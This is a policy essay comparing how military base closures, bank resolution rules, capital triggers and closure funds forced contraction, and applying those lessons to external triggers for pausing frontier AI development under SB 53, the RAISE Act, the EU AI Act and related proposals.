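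Suppose a closure list names 25 bases in 25 House districts. If members could amend the list, the 25 who represent those districts could trade votes with colleagues to remove their bases until few were left on it. If members can't amend it, the other 410 can help a colleague only by keeping all 25 bases open, which does nothing for their own districts.

Members had also agreed to the procedure before they knew which bases would be on the list. Mayer compares this to choosing behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people pick rules without knowing how those rules will affect them.

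In 2005 the commission accepted 119 of the department's recommendations unchanged, but it changed 58, rejected 13 and added 5 of its own.

By GAO's count, the first four rounds, from 1988 to 1995, closed 97 major bases, and the 2005 round closed 24. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that no more than two of the first 97 were still open. Tilghman (2025) reports in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* that each round cut the department's infrastructure by an average of about 5 percent, measured by replacement cost.

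Members of Congress who lost a base could still protest. In 1995 Frank Tejeda, whose San Antonio district was losing a huge base, admitted that his speech to the House was probably a "primal scream". The House then voted 343 to 75 against overturning the list of closures.

The department has estimated that the closures save $12 billion a year, but Tilghman reports that auditors concluded in 2022 that the older estimates were probably no longer valid. The five rounds had cost $64.5 billion through 2020, about 50% more than the commissions expected.

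### Why there has been no round since 2005

In 1995 the commission voted to close Kelly Air Force Base in Texas and McClellan Air Force Base in California, neither of which was on the department's list. The closures threatened about 23,000 civilian jobs in two states that mattered in the next year's presidential election. President Clinton could not remove the two bases without rejecting the whole list, so he accepted it and proposed to keep most of the jobs in place by hiring private contractors. Many in Congress thought he had manipulated a neutral process, and Congress refused requests for new rounds of closures in 1997, 1998 and 1999.

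Congress did authorize another round of base closures for 2005, but by then the country was at war and the defense budget was growing. The earlier rounds had all taken place while the budget was falling. The Defense Department used the new round largely to reorganize, and only 24 of its 813 actions were major closures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, an assistant defense secretary later said that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its facilities. The round's cost rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35 billion, an increase of 53 percent after inflation.

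This round is the most relevant of the five to AI developers because the organization was growing. It had a legal procedure for shrinking but used much of it to build.

From then on Congress refused every request for a new round, including those in the department's budgets for each fiscal year from 2013 to 2018, and regularly barred the department from spending money even to propose or plan one. *Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, attributes the refusals largely to the 2005 overruns and to fears for local economies. Those fears are often exaggerated. Mayer cites studies finding that communities usually end up better off, but a member of Congress may face an election well before that happens.

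The department's evidence for closing bases was also weak. In 2017 it estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but auditors said the analysis wasn't accurate enough for Congress to rely on. A 2018 law let state governors volunteer a base for closure, but none had done so by April 2019.

The department has not asked for a round since 2017. In August 2026 it sought the power to sell property itself and spend the proceeds on its own programs (Bennet, *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*, 2026). Keeping the money might make it keener to give up land, but no independent body would choose what to sell. Two months later the department invited states to bid for a new base, which would be the first built in the country since the 1980s (Federal News Network, *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’*, 2026).

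### Banks that plan their own failure

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to write living wills, which are plans for their own rapid and orderly failure through ordinary bankruptcy, without a public rescue. The law therefore makes managers plan a kind of contraction that they seldom plan unprompted, according to the research on decline. Two regulators judge the plans: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks.

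In 2014 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC finished reviewing the second set of resolution plans, which 11 of the largest banks had submitted in 2013, and found shortcomings in all of them. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) lists unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. The banks had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes needed for an orderly failure. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, is quoted in NAFCU's *Regulators say banks' 'living wills' not good enough* (2014), and thought the plans showed that the banks had little ability to cope without government support.

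Decline denial would explain plans like these, but so would the high cost of simplifying a bank with thousands of subsidiaries. A bank that expects never to fail has little reason to pay that cost.

Only the FDIC formally found the 2013 plans not credible. The law allowed penalties only if both regulators agreed, so the banks got another year to improve, as American Banker reported at the time. This forbearance was defensible, since nobody had much experience writing or judging such plans.

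In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected plans for the first time. They found that the plans from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo were not credible or were unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's.

The five banks had until October 1 to fix the problems. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016), if a bank missed the deadline, the regulators could demand more capital or restrict its growth. If it still hadn't complied after two years under these measures, they could make it sell parts of its business.

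Regulators accepted four banks' plans that December but rejected Wells Fargo's, and barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying companies outside banking. They accepted its revised plan in April 2017. A deadline and a penalty that grew with time got banks to write better plans, but this didn't show whether anyone would use such a plan when a large bank failed.

### Tying supervisors to a number

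In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, became insolvent because interest rates rose. Supervisors let many stay open, and this forbearance proved costly. They waited because their insurance fund could not pay all the depositors and because closing an association made its losses public immediately, while keeping it open left some hope of recovery.

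The owners of an insolvent savings and loan association had no equity left to lose, so they could make risky investments with insured deposits and keep any profits. Some also had political help. In 1987 five senators met regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a campaign donor whose association was under investigation. The association failed two years later at a cost of about $3 billion. Cleaning up the whole industry cost taxpayers roughly $124 billion.

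Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, rules that require supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls to certain levels. Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth. If its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to take control of it, unless they record why another course would be better.

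After the rules took effect, banks held more capital and few failed, but the 1990s were also prosperous, so the financial crisis was a harder test. In 2011, Congress's auditors examined the banks that had gone through the process for lack of capital since 2008 and then failed. Every one had caused a loss to the insurance fund, and as a share of assets these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process. Supervisors told the auditors that the rules still helped them close banks in an orderly way.

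Much of the problem was the indicator, reported capital. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million, so its capital is $8 million. Its loans then lose $9 million in value, but its managers have recognized only $3 million of the loss. The bank reports capital of $5 million and looks healthy, although its assets are worth $1 million less than its debts. A supervisor who waits for reported capital to fall to 2 percent of assets will close the bank far too late.

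Supervisors can also distort the measurement that triggers restrictions. In May 2008 the regulator of IndyMac, a large California lender, let it count $18 million it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper and spared it the restrictions that came with a lower one. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

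Silicon Valley Bank avoided the trigger without such special treatment, because the rules let it leave large losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital. It was therefore in the top capital category in March 2023. On March 9 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The 1991 rules have limited forbearance when supervisors know that a bank's capital is below the required level. They have done less about the period before the bank reports its losses, when supervisors may have good reason to worry but the reported capital is not yet low enough to require them to act.

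### Bonds that were supposed to convert first

Contingent convertible bonds go further because they need no supervisor. An investor lends a bank money on the condition that the debt turns into shares or is cancelled if the bank's capital ratio falls below a set level. The bank then owes less when it needs relief. The trigger is usually set at 5.125 or 7 percent of risk-weighted assets. Most of these bonds also have a second trigger, which lets an authority impose the loss if it judges that the bank can't otherwise survive.

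In the best-known failures, authorities acted while the ratio was still above the automatic trigger. Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, reported a ratio of about 10 percent in March 2017. Depositors withdrew their money over the following weeks, and in June the European authorities wiped out its convertible bonds and sold the bank to a rival for one euro.

A risk-weighted capital ratio doesn't respond to a run. Say a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 percent. Customers withdraw $30 billion, and the bank pays them in cash, which counts as having no risk. Neither its capital nor its risk-weighted assets change, so the ratio stays at 12 percent even if the bank has only a few days' cash left. The ratio falls once the bank has to sell assets at a loss, and by then supervisors have usually stepped in.

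Some economists have proposed using the bank's share price instead, because it moves within minutes. But prices can fall for reasons unrelated to the bank's health, and speculators might drive them down to force a conversion. A higher capital trigger would act sooner, but it could also start the panic it was meant to prevent, since investors might take any conversion as proof that the bank was failing. Designers have found it very hard to make an automatic trigger that is both early and reliable.

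### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, had nearly all of these mechanisms in place. It was among the 11 banks whose American living wills fell short in 2014. Switzerland had also written its own rules for too-big-to-fail banks after rescuing UBS, its other large bank, in 2008. Under the Swiss plan, the regulator, FINMA, could cancel Credit Suisse's shares, write off its convertible bonds and turn about 57 billion francs of other debt into new capital. The bank would then have restructured under supervision, without public money.

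After years of scandals and losses at the bank, customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last three months of 2022. The bank still reported a capital ratio of 14.1 percent, twice the higher of the usual trigger levels. On March 15, 2023, its share price collapsed after its largest shareholder ruled out investing more. The central bank lent it tens of billions of francs, but the withdrawals continued.

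On Sunday, March 19, the Swiss government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. It used emergency powers to let the deal proceed without a shareholder vote at either bank, backed further central bank loans and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. FINMA had the restructuring plan ready but did not use it. The finance minister said that following it would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

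The convertible bonds did absorb a loss, but through an order from FINMA rather than the automatic trigger. FINMA told the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of them, arguing that the state's extraordinary support had met a condition in the contracts. Bondholders were furious because shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received 3 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, finding that the bank had met its capital requirements. FINMA said it would appeal.

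The officials would say the planning was useful, since it gave them a fallback if UBS had refused and probably some bargaining power over UBS. Taxpayers were also unharmed, because UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it. Credit Suisse did contract, since it no longer exists as a separate bank.

But the case shows that an authority may not follow a drastic plan even when it is ready. The officials had a trigger, a plan and legal power, yet they judged the plan more dangerous than improvising. It was meant to let one huge bank fail safely for everyone else, and they did not trust it to do that over a single weekend when investors were already nervous.

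### Paying for closure in advance

A nuclear power station stops earning money when it shuts, and its owner then has to pay to dismantle it. American regulators therefore require owners to build up a decommissioning fund while the station is running, usually in a trust that the owner can't spend on anything else. A similar reserve would make a pause cheaper for Corvane, the invented AI developer.

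The funds have mostly ensured that some money is available, though not always enough. When the Vermont Yankee station closed at the end of 2014, its fund held about $665 million, and its owner expected decommissioning to cost $1.24 billion in total. Federal rules allow 60 years for the work, so the owner planned to leave the station standing for decades while the fund grew. In 2019 it sold the site to a demolition company that promised to finish most of the work by 2030.

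In 2020 the British government added about £5 billion of public money to a fund for dismantling a group of aging reactors, because the expected cost had risen well beyond what the fund could cover.

The owners had already decided to close their reactors, so neither shortfall kept one running. Setting money aside determines who pays for a contraction, but someone still has to order it.

Mining companies can go bankrupt and leave the damage behind, so regulators often require a reclamation bond, a guarantee that pays for restoring the land if the company doesn't. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left water full of acid and metals. The state held less than $10 million in guarantees because regulators had set the bond for an ordinary closure and hadn't allowed for a leak. The cleanup has cost the public well over $100 million.

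Some American states let large coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay for restoration out of their own resources. In May 2015 Wyoming found that one of them, Alpha Natural Resources, was no longer financially strong enough to qualify, and ordered it to replace $411 million of these promises with real guarantees within 90 days. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, and the state settled for a priority claim to $61 million.

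Wyoming's trigger was clear, and its regulators acknowledged that Alpha had met it. But enforcing the rule could have closed two large mines in a state that depended on coal for jobs and taxes. A self-bond is a company's own promise to pay for restoration, so it is worth least when the company can't pay its debts, which is when the state needs it. Wyoming avoided a loss because the company that took over the mines bought outside guarantees.

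### Which triggers worked, and why

Base closure, the clearest success, had no numerical trigger. The law set a date by which the commission had to produce a list, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Bank capital is a precise number, but it often changed too late. A number makes inaction easier to spot, which is why outsiders could identify what IndyMac's regulator had done. But it helps only if it changes while there is still time to act. Where no such number exists, a fixed date for a decision may be a better trigger.

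An outside authority is less likely to force a contraction that would hurt something else it is responsible for. The base closure commissioners had an unusually small stake in the result. They served for only one round, and none of them had to win an election in a town that lost its base. Wyoming's regulators, by contrast, worked for a government that depended partly on coal revenue. The Swiss officials were responsible for the whole financial system, so they could not treat Credit Suisse's closure as one bank's problem.

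Money matters to the authority that orders a contraction as well as to the organization that has to shrink. Supervisors kept insolvent savings associations open partly because they could not afford to close them. But Mayer notes that Congress appropriated the money in advance for the base closure rounds after 1988, which made it harder for opponents to block closures through the yearly budget.

Even an automatic rule works only if legislators leave it alone. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman law, which set yearly limits on the federal deficit and imposed spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. According to Mayer, when the cuts came due, legislators postponed the limits, then left some programs out of the calculation, and finally raised the limits. He argues that Congress will give up control only over a narrow question whose goal it already agrees on, such as which surplus bases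 to close, and not over the budget as a whole.

Local governments and community groups in southern California spent close to $1 million trying to influence the 1995 base closure commission, but Long Beach still lost its naval shipyard. Opponents of closures had much more success afterwards, when they only needed Congress not to create another commission. The power to close bases by commission expired in 2006, whereas bank supervisors still have to follow the 1991 capital rules because those rules stay in force until Congress repeals them.

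## External triggers for pausing AI, compared with conditional commitments

Bank supervisors can close a bank against its owners' wishes. The two American state laws written for frontier developers don't give any official a similar power to stop a training run. They require companies to publish and follow their own safety rules. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but most external triggers for a pause are still proposals.

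### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and it followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

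Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The ten subjects don't include conditions for stopping, so a company can obey the law with a framework that never calls for a pause.

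If a framework promises a pause, the company must keep that promise while it remains in the framework. But the company can remove it without anyone's approval. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Corvane, the invented developer, could raise its biology threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change at the end of the month.

SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the invented figures from earlier, a pause cost Corvane $10 billion, 10,000 times as much. The law probably does more by making a breach harder to hide than by fining the company. Companies may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. They must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the law protects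 employees who report dangers.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. Anthropic replaced its general pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law may have had nothing to do with the change, since the company gave other reasons and had been working on the revision for about a year. But lawyers at other companies can still see the advantage of a vaguer commitment.

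New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The legislature's original version would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach and does not require a pause either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state also dropped a requirement for outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes, but companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

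New York, unlike California, will have a new office to administer its law. The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and will write rules under the law and charge large developers for the cost of oversight. With its own staff and income, the office could learn a great deal about these companies, even if it can't order them to stop.

Congress might override both laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill's prospects are hard to judge because Democrats take control of both houses in January.

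### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with those rules, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

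The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and a panel of scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission may then hold talks with the provider before ordering anything. If the provider offers in these talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. This is an unusual way to make a company's promise credible. The company chooses what to offer but can't change it alone afterwards.

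The words "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" suit a model that a company sells in Europe much better than they suit a training run or a model that only the company's own researchers use. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a broader, voluntary code of practice under the act, agreeing to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They make that judgment using criteria they have set, so in this respect the code resembles the conditional commitments they had already published.

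### The White House Accord

The American federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In August 2026 it completed a framework under which it asks companies to show it powerful new models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

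*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

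The signatories set no dates until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

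The auditors have no deadline. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

The Accord is a weaker trigger for a pause than some of the companies' own policies, because it doesn't name any finding that would require a company to pause. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring didn't work, the company could keep training while it fixed it. But a later rule could build on the audits if the auditors are good and someone outside the company sees their reports. The Accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law.

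### What employees and Amodei have asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which would include ways to check whether a company or country has really slowed down. They did not ask for a pause. The signers could have pressed their own managers to slow down, but they went to a government, presumably because they doubted that one company would do it alone.

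Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

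Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can restrict or close the bank, while an evaluator from a group such as METR can only examine the evidence and report on it. Under his plan the evaluators would see training as it happened, so they could at least notice if a company interpreted an awkward result too generously.

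Amodei's November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to govern the overall pace. The last would let the government block training that it considered too risky. The speed limit would require a company with a much stronger new model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Reuters pointed out this gap in a report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*.

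The wait is the closest thing in the plan to an automatic trigger. It begins when a much stronger model exists, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous, so a company gains nothing by arguing that a worrying test was inconclusive. Someone still has to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a company could release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would prevent this.

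Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new law, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. Liability makes ignoring a warning more expensive, but it can't replace the power to order a stop, because a court awards damages after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

### California's December bills

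California legislators introduced several stronger bills on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses two of them in *RTFB*, a commentary on their text. The state's attorney general co-sponsors both. AB 1 would add embedded evaluators and tougher enforcement to SB 53, lower the law's size threshold to 10^25 operations, and treat runaway self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It also has a section on emergency shutdown.

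SB 27 is the more aggressive bill. It would limit the share of its computing power a company can use for AI research and development, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. The government could go further and limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. California has only just begun to consider these bills, and the legislature may change them a great deal or reject them.

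A limit on computing is attractive as a trigger because officials can count chip-hours far more easily than they can measure danger. But if the limit were 40 percent of a company's computing power, a company that doubled its total could double the amount it used for research without breaking the rule. It could also describe some research as service to customers. One OpenAI employee who likes other parts of SB 27 told his followers that he was worried about fractional caps. An absolute cap would prevent research computing from growing with the company's total, but it would hurt fast-growing companies most, and officials would have to revise the number as algorithms became more efficient.

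### Money for a pause and control of the chips

A pause fund, modeled on nuclear operators' decommissioning funds, would remove one of the best excuses for not pausing. Neither Amodei's five principles nor the main provisions of the two California bills include such a fund.

Suppose Corvane has revenue of $40 billion a year and spends $2 billion a month on salaries and chip leases. A fund to cover those expenses during a six-month pause would need $12 billion, which would take three years to raise if the law made Corvane pay in 10 percent of its revenue. That is slow for AI, so a regulator might demand a larger first payment or a bank guarantee. The trustee should release the money only when the regulator or an evaluator confirms that training has stopped. A self-bond like those Wyoming accepted from its coal companies would be useless here, because Corvane would be promising to pay for a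 pause out of income that the pause had reduced.

A regulator could also act through the companies that supply computing power. A law might require a cloud company to suspend a developer's large training jobs when the regulator orders it, while leaving the developer enough capacity to serve customers. The suspension would be quick, and the cloud company's records could later confirm that training had stopped. The cloud company would need a legal duty to do this because it has no reason of its own to interfere.

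The method fits some developers better than others. Anthropic rents much of its capacity, but Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centers, so it has no independent supplier to receive the order. Suppliers would also struggle to distinguish a training job from heavy use by customers, particularly in reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time producing answers. Developers could be required to label their jobs, and evaluators could check the labels.

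### The arguments against an outside trigger

Many people distrust companies that ask for regulation. After an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown, Scientific American reported that skeptics saw such announcements as business strategy, and noted that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Heavy rules can protect large firms from small ones that can't afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills put their meaningful restrictions only on frontier developers, which would put those developers at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for a cap on research or a compulsory wait, but it is less convincing for audits and paperwork, which a rich company can easily pay for.

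Capture can also happen slowly, after the law has passed. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic for two years may come to share its employees' views or hope to be hired there. Appointments to the base closure commission lasted for a single round, and evaluators could likewise move to another company after a fixed term. They should also be paid by someone other than the company they are evaluating, which the Accord doesn't provide for.

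A more serious objection is that danger is hard to measure. If Anthropic's own scientists could not tell whether its models were dangerous in biology, officials with less access will not do better. Bank supervisors had a precise number to watch and still acted too late. Supporters of an outside trigger can answer that a stop need not wait for proof. Computing limits and compulsory waits don't depend on measuring danger, and embedded evaluators would have the same access as the company's scientists. However, a rule that applies regardless of danger will also stop some harmless models, which matters more the longer the stop lasts. A 60-day delay is therefore much easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

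An American regulator could stop every American developer, but foreign rivals, mainly in China, would remain free to catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on, and weaker models and algorithms to steal. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports.

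Both answers are reasonable for a short delay. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind, and a third of its progress comes from copying American models. If American developers stopped for six months, it would gain four months on them rather than six, and would still be behind. If they stopped for a year, it would draw level. So the objection leaves room for an outside trigger but limits how long a purely national pause can last, which is why both the employees and Amodei also want an international agreement.

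An official with the power to stop a company may not use it. Supervisors kept insolvent savings associations open, and the Swiss government chose not to follow its plan for Credit Suisse. The temptation not to act could be stronger with AI. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and a regulator who answered to him would know that. The usual remedy is to reverse the default, so that the company must stop unless the regulator gives written reasons for letting it continue. Bank law already does something like this once capital falls to 2 percent of assets. It also helps if more than one authority can act. If a federal agency does nothing, California's attorney general might still step in, which is a reason to be wary of overriding state laws. Amodei likewise wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

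#### When slowing down together is illegal

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow down AI looks similar. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from regulators would help.

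The lawsuit may well fail. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But the risk of a long case could discourage companies from discussing when to pause, which they would need to do to pause jointly.

This problem is an argument for external triggers. If a law orders four companies to stop, each has to comply, and they don't need to agree on anything. But a company that announces it will pause if its rivals do is trying to make a joint pause easier, and a hostile lawyer could describe the announcement as an invitation to collude.

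### Five arrangements side by side

The table compares five ways of deciding that a developer must stop. The last column covers a regulator with broad power to halt both training and sales, which the European Commission may not have.

| | Self-judged pledge | Competitor-contingent pledge | Pledge checked by outside evaluators | Law enforcing the company's own framework | Regulator's stop power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
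| What is the trigger? | The company's test result | A test result plus facts about rivals | The company's test result | Whatever the framework specifies | A risk or event defined in law |
| Who decides it has occurred? | The company | The company | The company, but evaluators can contradict it | The company first, possibly a court later | The regulator, subject to appeal |
| What must then happen? | What the pledge says | The same, but only if rivals qualify | What the pledge says | What the framework says, or a fine | What the regulator orders |
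| Who can change the rule? | The company | The company | The company, with evaluators watching | The company, if it publishes its reasons | The legislature |
| Speed | Hours, if managers are willing | Slower, since rivals must be assessed | Days to weeks | Hours if the company complies, months or years if it doesn't | Weeks, or hours in an emergency |
| Most likely error | Continuing with a dangerous model | Continuing in a close race | Continuing despite a warning | Continuing under a weak framework | Stopping a safe model, or not daring to stop a dangerous one |
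| Ease of evasion | Easy | Easiest | Hard to do secretly | Easy to amend, risky to lie | Hard, short of moving abroad or changing the law |

The arrangements can be combined. Evaluators would be far more useful to a regulator than to a company that could ignore their findings, and without evaluators, a regulator might not learn of a problem until the model was on sale.

### One disputed test result

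Suppose Corvane has a new model three weeks from release. It recruits 40 people with no training in biology and asks them to complete a laboratory exercise resembling one step in making a dangerous virus. Half may use the model, and the rest may use only the internet. Twelve of the 20 people with the model succeed, compared with seven of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about one time in ten. The head of safety considers the result a warning, but the head of product thinks it could easily be chance. A larger trial would take four months.

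Under Corvane's self-judged pledge, the chief executive decides whether the trial result shows that the model "could substantially help a novice". A cautious chief executive could delay the release that afternoon, while another could note that the result falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance and go ahead with the release. Outsiders might never learn that the trial took place.

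Now suppose the pledge applies only if every serious rival has strong safeguards. One rival is due to release a similar model next month, and Corvane knows little about how that rival protects its models. Because the condition isn't clearly met, Corvane has no obligation under the pledge, and the two executives don't need to settle their argument about the trial.

Embedded evaluators would have seen the trial's design and raw numbers. They would write that the result is unresolved and recommend waiting for the larger study. Corvane could still release the model, but it would have to do so despite a written objection that might become public. That could be enough to deter a company with a reputation for caution, but it might not deter one in a close race. METR's doubts about the automated research threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

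Because the pledge is in Corvane's framework, SB 53 requires Corvane to follow it. Corvane doesn't have to report the trial within 15 days, as it would a "critical safety incident", because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. It must summarize the assessment when it releases the model, and many outsiders would learn of the result only then. A worried employee could tell the attorney general earlier, but the attorney general would then have to persuade a court that 12 against 7 is "substantial" help. Meanwhile, Corvane could amend the framework to require a statistically significant result.

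A regulator could order Corvane to wait. An honest company and an honest regulator can read the trial the same way and still disagree about pausing, because they may weigh differently the risks of releasing a dangerous model and pausing a safe one. Suppose both put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20 percent. As in an earlier example, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 200, and pausing causes a loss of 10. Counting everyone's losses, a pause is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10/200, or 5 percent. But if Corvane would bear only 20 of the 200 and all of the 10, it gains from pausing only if the chance is above 10/20, or 50 percent. At 20 percent, Corvane would therefore release the model, but a regulator that counts everyone's losses would order it to wait.

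The regulator's own incentives could distort the decision in the other direction. If it expects blame for an attack but hardly notices Corvane's lost income, it may treat a pause as costing only 2. It would then stop any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, which would also hurt drug companies waiting for a useful biology model. A right of appeal would help, as long as the model stayed on hold during the appeal.

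The European Commission might not act in time anyway. It would need to hear about the trial, examine it and probably talk to Corvane, all within three weeks, and its order would cover only Europe. A rule that automatically held the release whenever evaluators called a result unresolved would avoid the rush. Corvane would run the larger trial, and the regulator would decide with better evidence in four months. If that trial was also ambiguous, as Anthropic's was, the regulator would have to either extend the hold indefinitely or allow the release of a model it still could not call safe.
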